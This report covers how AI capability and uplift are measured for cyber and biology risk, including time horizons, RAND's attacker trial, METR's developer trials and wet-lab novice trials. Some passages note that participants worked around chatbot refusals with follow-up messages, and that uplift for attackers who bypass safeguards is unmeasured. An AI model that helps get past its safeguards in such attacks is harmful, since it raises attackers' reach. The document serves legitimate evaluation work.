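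Errors in estimated task times distort the measured trend when they are concentrated among the shortest or longest tasks. Suppose the time horizon appears to rise from 2 hours to 8 in a year, doubling every six months. If the 8-hour tasks really take people 4 hours, the horizon doubled only once in those twelve months. METR accepts that a consistent error in its estimates for long tasks could have made progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

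Time limits cause an error in the other direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If people have to stop after eight hours and only successes count, both tasks appear to take the same time, although 78% of people would finish the first and 7% the second. This makes the horizons of the best models too short. In the later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR lengthened a task's human time to account for failures where it knew how many people had succeeded.

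Human times for the shortest tasks can also affect the estimated doubling time. Peters and Lyptus both began with GPT-2, released in 2019, but Peters found a doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus found 9.8. Working back from six minutes at Peters's rate gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.04 seconds, while The Decoder's chart of the Lyptus results starts at 30 seconds. Different human times for the shortest tasks may explain part of this gap. The treatment of old models may explain more, since Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every CTF challenge without running them. The trend since 2024 is a safer measure of current progress because it doesn't depend on GPT-2's score.

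### When the timed tasks run out

An evaluator needs tasks that the model often fails to locate its horizon. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can still compare models, although the results then understate what the newest ones can do.

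Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon has to be extrapolated. With the slope from the worked example, a model that succeeds on 95% of 12-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of 73 hours. If it succeeds on 98%, the horizon is about 220 hours. That three-point difference triples the horizon, but six tasks are too few to measure it.

METR has the same difficulty and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A few tasks can also have a large effect on estimates near the top of the scale. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done unusually well on a few public machine-learning research problems, and METR found no sign that it had memorised them.

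The most recent model entry on METR's results page is from May 2026, and newer measures of cyber ability don't use human time. AISI now also compares models with one another, and found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines scores from about fifteen cyber tests into one index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The index supports AISI's finding of a jump, more clearly for Mythos Preview than for GPT-5.5. Evaluators can keep using such measures after they run out of timed tasks, but can't use them to say how many hours of human work a model could do.

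### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

The method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, and related that difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

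Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

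The correction mainly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their tasks were mostly software engineering, so the flat stretch may not exist for cyber tasks. If it does, Peters's six minutes and AISI's 16 minutes both fall inside it, and small differences between models there could look like large differences in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one.

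They also found that repeated runs provide less information than they seem to. When a model attempted a task several times, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the probabilities from the usual curve, the figure would have been about 60%. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore learn more from adding tasks than from adding runs, even though each new task needs a measured or estimated human completion time. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead.

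On some kinds of work, AI success depends so little on task length that small changes in the success rate move the horizon a lot. Clark describes an MIT study of about 3,000 workplace tasks in which AI success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded on 50% of tasks lasting three to four hours and 70% of those lasting one minute. By the third quarter of 2025, they had reached 50% on one-week tasks and 70% on one-hour tasks. These figures imply a slope (β) of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.86 in the worked example. If a model improves from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length, its 50% horizon grows 1.6-fold when β is 0.86 and 7.6-fold when β is 0.2. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate at each task length alongside the horizon.

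## Randomised trials of AI-assisted attackers

A time horizon shows how hard a task an AI system can do by itself, but not how much faster a person works with it. People may ask the system the wrong questions, reject good answers or waste hours on bad ones. To measure the speed-up, or uplift, researchers run a randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

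If people choose whether to use AI, as the teams in the NeuroGrid contest did, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with the differences between those who want it and those who don't. A comparison based on one AI-assisted person is weaker still. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, the AI-assisted novice was one of the two authors, and the comparison times were those that earlier players reported in a survey. This doesn't show how long she would have taken without AI.

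### Designing the trial

Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and incentives are different. Several of the 16 practitioners with experience of uplift studies interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raised this problem. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, also worried that its simulated networks weren't realistic enough for the measured uplift to mean anything.

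AI may help beginners and experienced people by different amounts, so researchers often divide participants into skill tiers. They need to do this with a test or questionnaire before the trial starts. If they sort people afterwards by performance, some novices will end up in the upper tier because AI helped them.

Researchers then assign people at random within each skill tier. Tossing a coin for each of 40 novices has about a 15% chance of producing a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15. Assigning people in small blocks avoids this. For example, of every four novices who enrol, two get AI and two don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocks for trials with fewer than 500 people. It also advises measuring everyone's expertise and experience with AI beforehand, since these are likely to have the most influence on how much AI helps.

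Trials can also randomise tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so the trial needs fewer participants. But a novice who learns a technique from AI during one task can use it in a later task without AI. Randomising tasks therefore suits people doing work they already know. For beginners, it is safer to randomly assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout.

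The control group always has some tools, and these determine whether the trial measures the total effect of AI or the marginal effect of a new model. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment, from June 2023, in which people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. That control is sensible for a claim about what ChatGPT adds to the web, but it would understate the advantage over somebody with no internet access. If the AI group also gets a better-designed workspace, some of its speed may come from the workspace, so the guidelines recommend giving controls the same layout with the AI features disabled.

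It is harder to decide whether participants should be trained to use AI. One of the experts told Paskov and colleagues that people who have never used a chatbot may gain little from one in a day, but might do much better after six months of practice. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, most of the practitioners interviewed for that standard thought participants in safety tests should have AI training or already know the tools. A trial with trained participants is a better guide to what determined attackers could do, while a trial without training better shows what an average beginner would do today, and the two results could differ a lot.

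The time limit and the main outcome depend on each other. If most people will finish, researchers can compare completion times. If most will fail, researchers learn more from the share who finish by a deadline or the number of intermediate steps each person completes. A pilot with a few people in each tier will usually show which to expect.

Researchers should name one primary outcome before they collect any data. A trial with three tasks, two tiers and two outcomes allows twelve comparisons. If AI has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level.

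### How many people

Suppose the logarithms of people's completion times have a standard deviation of σ, and AI speeds people up by a factor of r. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (ln r)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance threshold and 2.81 for a 0.5% threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table uses σ = 0.67, the rough estimate from METR's data.

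| True speed-up | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 212 | 360 |
| 1.4 | 63 | 106 |
| 2.2 | 12 | 20 |

These numbers assume that everyone finishes, so a trial of hard tasks needs more people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI, because the field is young and early false results could mislead later work. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. With σ at 0.67, that is a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 times. Detecting it would take about 330 to 590 people in total at the 0.5% threshold, and about 200 to 350 at the 5% threshold. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, so most could have detected only larger effects.

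Showing that AI helps novices more than experienced people is even harder. According to the guidelines, it takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. A trial barely large enough to detect a speed-up therefore usually can't show which group gained more.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. Such a description is valuable, particularly early on, because it can reveal that participants misunderstood the task or never used the AI's best features. But it can't support a claim that AI makes attackers twice as fast.

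The analysis plan should also specify how researchers will handle data from participants who break the rules. The standard method is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if someone in the AI group never opened the chatbot. Researchers publish the dated plan before the trial so readers can see whether the outcome or the exclusions changed later.

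### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI. The participants were novices and more technical people, none of them expert attackers. They attempted three complete attack chains, with challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

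Almost nobody completed the harder chains, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps on them. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so the relative increases are unclear. An 18-point rise from 2% to 20% would multiply the novices' completion rate by 10, while a rise from 60% to 78% would multiply it by 1.3.

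RAND says its estimates for completing whole chains are generally not statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why 157 people were too few. If each tier had 39 people with AI and 39 without, and about 30% finished, the 18-point estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. The margin for the 13-point gap between the tiers would be about 29 points. The results are therefore compatible with AI helping novices much more than technical people, and also with no difference between the two groups.

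AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of improving their performance evenly. RAND could detect this pattern because it scored the steps separately. The pattern matters for defence because a tool that gets beginners past the first steps may increase the number of people attempting attacks, even if few succeed.

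Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Under the assumptions in the sample-size table, seven finishers per group would have been enough for a ratio of 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level. So probably either very few novices finished or their times varied much more than under those assumptions.

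The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured uplift from chatbots with working safeguards. To estimate the uplift for an attacker who can bypass them, researchers would have to give participants a model without safeguards.

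### Why comparing finishers misleads

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish may still differ between groups. Suppose 100 people work without AI and 100 with it, with an eight-hour limit. Without AI, 10 people finish, in an average of 3 hours. With AI, 10 similar people finish in an average of 1.5 hours, and 20 people who would have failed without it finish in 6 hours each. The mean for all 30 finishers is (10 × 1.5 + 20 × 6)/30, or 4.5 hours. AI appears to have made people take 1.5 times as long, although it helped all 30 finishers.

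| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time of finishers | 3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Finished within eight hours | 10% | 30% |
| Mean time within the limit, everyone included | 7.5 hours | 6.95 hours |
| Total hours worked per success | 75 | 23 |

The last three rows include all 200 people, so their comparisons are still randomised, and each measures something different. Completion by the deadline rises by 20 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 31). The mean time within the limit falls by only 33 minutes (interval about 4 minutes to just over an hour), because most people in both groups used the full eight hours. Hours per success fall by a factor of 3.2, which would matter to a criminal group paying many people to try.

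A survival curve shows more than any single deadline. If everybody takes exactly the average time for their kind of person, 10% of the AI group and none of the control group have finished after 1.5 hours. The control group reaches 10% at 3 hours and the two groups stay level until 6 hours, so a four-hour deadline would show no effect. Publishing both curves, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for laboratory tasks, lets readers see when the groups differ.

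Comparing only finishers can also overstate AI's speedup. Suppose the original 10 people still take 3 hours with AI, but the 20 new finishers take only 1 hour each because AI gives them a solution. The finishers' mean falls to 1.7 hours, a speedup ratio of 1.8, although AI hasn't sped up anyone who could already do the task. RAND's ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 could therefore be too high or too low.

Researchers may still want to know how much faster AI makes people who would finish without it. They can't identify these people in the AI group, but they can bound the speed-up if they assume that AI never stops anyone from finishing. In the first example, 10 of the 30 AI finishers must then be people who would have finished without it. If those are the fastest 10, they average 1.5 hours and the speed-up is 2. If they are the slowest 10, they average 6 hours and the speed-up is 0.5. This range is wide,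 but the finishers' times don't support a narrower one.

### RAND's retest with agents

After the trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process stopped responding.

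RAND's two studies provide a human baseline and an AI time for those challenges. The typical participant would have needed more than eight hours, if they could have finished at all, and the agent needed less than one. The speed-up over such a participant is therefore at least eightfold. The trial included no experts, and the speed-up over them could be far smaller. The ratio also leaves out the time needed to install and set up the agent.

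The retest doesn't overturn the trial's findings, which concern what people achieved with the chatbots of 2025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such findings. Under that template, RAND's finding would be roughly that, among novices attempting the easiest chain, access to 2025 chatbots raised completion by an estimated 18 percentage points compared with working without AI. The retest used a different kind of AI, an agent that does the work itself rather than a chatbot that advises a person.

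The retest makes the trial less useful as a guide to current risk. RAND published the trial in May 2026 and the retest four weeks later. The retest used AI that was already available in April, so a reader who took "limited evidence of uplift" as a description of AI in general would have been wrong even when the trial came out. By December, models working alone were also breaking into AISI's Zero Energy range.

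RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these challenges. This is plausible because the prompts required no expertise, but the retest included no novices. Some people would fail at the installation, and others might not notice when the agent had stalled. A trial with as few as twenty people in each group could measure this, and the result would be clear if nearly everyone succeeded with the agent and almost nobody did without it.

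In the retest, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. This is informative about real attacks, since an intruder may find a system that somebody else has already broken into. But in a timed comparison it makes the second model look faster than it is, so evaluators should restore the target to its original state before every run.

Repeating a trial for each new model isn't practical because it requires new participants every time, but researchers can easily rerun the challenges with the AI alone. If a new agent solves challenges that people could not solve with the old chatbot, the trial's estimate of uplift is out of date. Researchers can then decide whether to recruit people again or move on to harder challenges, perhaps with active defenders.

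### Hidden AI use, changing models and unequal skill

People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 10% to 30%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits as much as the treatment group. The control group's completion rate rises to 14%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

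Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people in each group used AI:

effect of using AI = measured difference / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Here the formula gives 16/(1 − 0.2), or the original 20 points. It assumes that group assignment affects people only through their use of AI.

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring controls, lending them restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. Some proposed removing anyone who broke the rules, but that may introduce a new bias because people are more likely to cheat when they are stuck. If the 20 cheaters would all have failed on their own, removing them leaves 10 successes among 80 controls, or 12.5% instead of 10%. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis,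 use the amnesty to estimate how much cheating took place, and report the corrected figure beside the main result.

Models can also change during a trial without announcement. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the team no longer had access to the earlier version. If half the AI group took part before such a change and half after, the result averages over two different tools. Ideally, the developer guarantees a fixed version for the whole study. Otherwise, researchers can record the version and date of every session, enrol both tiers at a steady rate throughout, and check whether the effect changed partway through.

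Differences in participants' skill with AI distort the results less if researchers measure that skill first and randomise within each skill level. Even so, *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants may use AI less than researchers expect, or too much. Conversation logs can help researchers tell whether the model gave poor advice or the participant never asked for any.

Participants also know which group they are in. People who hoped for AI and didn't get it may give up sooner, which would exaggerate the uplift. This could have contributed to the onboarding effect in RAND's trial, which RAND attributes partly to motivation. Attackers may well persist longer because they have AI, so that part of the effect is real, but disappointment at being in the control group exists only in a trial. Paying people in both groups for reaching each step would reduce the problem.

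### Perceived and measured speed

METR's trial of software developers shows why people may be wrong about how much time AI saves them, although asking them would be much cheaper than running a trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on projects where they had worked for an average of five years. The developers first described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

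| | Change in task time with AI | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

Even after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down. They could still tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

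Becker and colleagues also used those forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. The tasks assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, and a simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. Adjusting for the forecast time without AI reduced this to 19%. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could be very small. Security researchers could ask participants for similar forecasts, provided they do so before assigning tasks to conditions.

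Screen recordings showed only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, so cheating doesn't explain the result. Developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

The slowdown may not apply to attackers. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their own large projects contributed to it, and an outside attacker usually lacks that familiarity. AI has also improved greatly since early 2025. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more worrying than the slowdown for claims about attacks, because many of these claims rely on someone's impression of how long the work would have taken without AI.

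### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (speed-up ratios of 1.22 and 1.04), but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

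Some developers declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours without AI. With AI, eight take 1.8 hours each and two take 12 minutes each. The speed-up across all ten is 20/14.8, or 1.35. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI does quickly, the trial measures a speed-up of 16/14.4, or 1.11.

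*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks resembled these or were better suited to AI, the trial underestimated the benefit. METR also thinks the true speed-up was probably higher, though it can't say by how much.

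Other problems add to the uncertainty. METR had reduced its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Some people worked on other things while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A trial of agents therefore has to record elapsed time and labour time separately.

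Surveys give much larger figures. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI. One of METR's reasons for caution is that its own staff, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group it studied. Newer tools could also have produced a real improvement since that trial, but the survey can't show how much of the threefold speed-up is real. The follow-up trial lost many of the people and tasks that would have helped to answer this.

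METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks, which RAND used, prevent participants from withholding the work that AI does best. METR could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study, but then the people who most dislike working without AI would be even more likely to decline to take part.

As testers come to depend on AI agents, security trials will also struggle to find and keep participants willing to work without them. Researchers can ask people to agree to either condition before assignment, pay controls well enough to stay, and offer them the AI afterwards. They should also report how many people left each group. If too many still refuse, the control group could use last year's model. More people would probably take part, but the trial would then measure only the new model's effect relative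 to the older one.

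## Baselines for biology evaluations

Laboratory workers can spend most of a project waiting, because working faster doesn't speed up growth, incubation or deliveries, just as a factory worker can't shorten machine-controlled time by hurrying. An evaluator has to know how much of the elapsed time is waiting before estimating how much AI could shorten the project.

### Hands-on work, waiting and repeats

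The table shows a hypothetical laboratory project carried out by someone with little experience. AI advice cuts planning from five days to one and halves the time lost to failed steps. It does not affect deliveries, growth or how fast the person handles samples.

| Part of the project | Elapsed days, without AI | Elapsed days, with AI | Labour days, without AI | Labour days, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
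| Planning | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hands-on work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting for deliveries | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for growth | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Redoing failed steps | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 46 | 23 | 15 |

The speed-up is 1.3 in elapsed time and 1.5 in labour time. Avoiding repeats saves ten days, while faster planning saves only four. Even with perfect advice, meaning instant planning and no failures, the work would still take 35 days, a speed-up of 1.7.

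When a failed step has to be repeated, the expected time to success is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. If a step takes 5 days and works half the time, a person needs 10 days on average to get it right. If advice raises the success rate to 75%, the average falls to 6.7 days, although each attempt still takes 5 days. An evaluator should therefore record the number of attempts as well as the dates.

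AI might reduce waiting time by suggesting a method that involves less of it, or a schedule in which deliveries arrive while something else is growing. Bad advice can also add waiting. If the person in the example orders the wrong material on the AI's advice and waits another 10 days for a replacement, the total rises from 46 days to 56 and the speed-up falls to less than 1.1.

### A trial with 153 novices

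Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

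The study's five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

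| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Median attempts to succeed at growing cells | 3 | 4 |
| Median time to succeed at growing cells | 31 days | 45 days |
| Mean time to grow cells, within a 53-day limit | 33.3 days | 39.3 days |
| Mean time for all three core tasks, within the same limit | 52.0 days | 51.9 days |

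The mean times within the limit include people who never finished, so they avoid the error of comparing only finishers. The means show a speed-up of 1.2 for growing cells, while the medians show 1.5. The difference in means is six days, with a 95% interval from one day to eleven. Six calendar days include about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory. But participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so those 17 hours aren't a measure of the labour AI saved on growing cells.

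That was the only significant difference among six comparisons of mean time, and six comparisons have about a 26% chance of producing at least one by luck. The lower number of attempts makes a real effect more plausible, because good advice would save time on a slow process by avoiding repeats.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. Active Site's researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. For each of the four tasks after basic training in handling liquids, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability that AI helped people progress, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

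In the DNA assembly task, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but didn't get the requests right any sooner. If the researchers had measured only the time to the first request, they would have reported a speed-up that didn't extend to correct requests.

### What nine completions can support

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the result, to 6.5% with AI and 5.3% without. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

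The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) were also too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

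The trial provides even less evidence about how fast people finish the whole sequence. About 94% of participants never finished, which puts both groups' mean times close to the 53-day limit. If 5% of a group finished and AI halved their time from 40 days to 20, the group's mean would fall by only one day. The trial's interval runs from 1.3 days faster with AI to 1.5 days slower, so it doesn't rule out a speedup that large. The results are much stronger evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't enable most novices to do the work in eight weeks.

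Newer models may help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed participants' conversations with the models for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. They found that the AI had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. Better advice should mean fewer repeats, but participants still have to ask for it and carry it out. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

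Another trial would show how much current models help, but these trials are slow and expensive. A co-author of the earlier trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy.

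### Ten novices under observation

In late 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reported a much smaller study. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine three-stage task with harmless bacteria. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

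The published results also allow a rough estimate of time. If each attempt at a stage took a day, finishers averaged 3.5 days with AI and 3.7 without. Nobody could finish in less than three days, because the first two stages ended with overnight growth. Even if AI had prevented every failure, finishers with AI would have been only 1.2 times as fast as those in the internet group.

Watching the participants revealed causes of delay that completion rates don't show. Some participants said o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers recommend that several observers take notes independently and record what people do instead of guessing what they are thinking.

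Observers also need a written rule for when to step in. At Los Alamos, experts helped participants who were stuck, so that everyone could attempt as much of the task as possible. This provides more data on the later stages, but evaluators can't tell how long people would have stayed stuck without help. An evaluator who also wants times can log when each person got stuck and when help arrived, then treat the unaided attempt as censored at the moment help arrived.

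As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that the AI group should have at least as many people as one divided by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that is at least 100 people. They want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing even one. A 95% chance requires about 300 people. Comparing times would require far more, because a single success is almost no evidence of how long successes usually take.

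### Written plans and troubleshooting questions

Written tests are cheaper and produce larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

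The fourfold gain was in accuracy, so it doesn't measure how much faster people worked. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. If novices spent longer on a question than the experts could, some of their advantage came from the extra time. The study collected participants' best guesses at regular intervals, so researchers could measure speed properly by comparing how long each group took to reach the same accuracy.

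Expert baselines on troubleshooting tests need similar care. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in laboratory work. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 0.574 on this test and experts scored 0.221. A participant has to identify every correct statement in a list, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. At work, the same expert could inspect the sample, consult a colleague or try something and see whether it helped. The expert score therefore doesn't show that experts can solve only 22% of the problems they meet at work.

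The system card also covers a trial in which people wrote plans for a virology task, though nobody produced a complete one. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both groups had AI, so this difference is the marginal effect of a newer model. The older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, with 5.6 failures, so differences of about one failure may be due to chance.

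| Type of test | What evaluators usually measure | What it can show about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Experts' scores or the number of serious errors | How long planning takes, if evaluators record it |
| Troubleshooting questions | The share of correct answers | Whether advice might prevent a repeat |
| Physical task | Finished work, attempts and dates | Elapsed time, including waiting and repeats |

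Physical trials give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and very few participants may finish. Written tests can use newer models and include experts, so they detect changes in capability better. Anthropic's recent assessments go well beyond the small effects in the 2025 trial. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In a June 2026 system card, it judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements concern what people could achieve, and neither reports how long the work takes a person or an AI.

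### When a faster plan saves little time

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The agents chose the next experiment, and the researchers compared their answers with the laboratory's decisions. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria in a median of 5 minutes per decision, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% in about 35 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra was therefore seven times as fast at choosing. But if the next experiment takes two weeks, 30 minutes makes almost no difference to the project. Choosing the wrong experiment could waste the whole two weeks. A scientist who spent a day on the decision and chose better could easily finish first. The laboratory's own choice may not have been the best one, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that the other 60% of an agent's advice would have wasted time.

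How well someone interprets results also affects how often experiments must be repeated. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of this skill, with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. An evaluator could turn such a test into evidence about speed by asking specialists how much repeated work each wrong answer would cause, then adding the expected delay to the time the model took.

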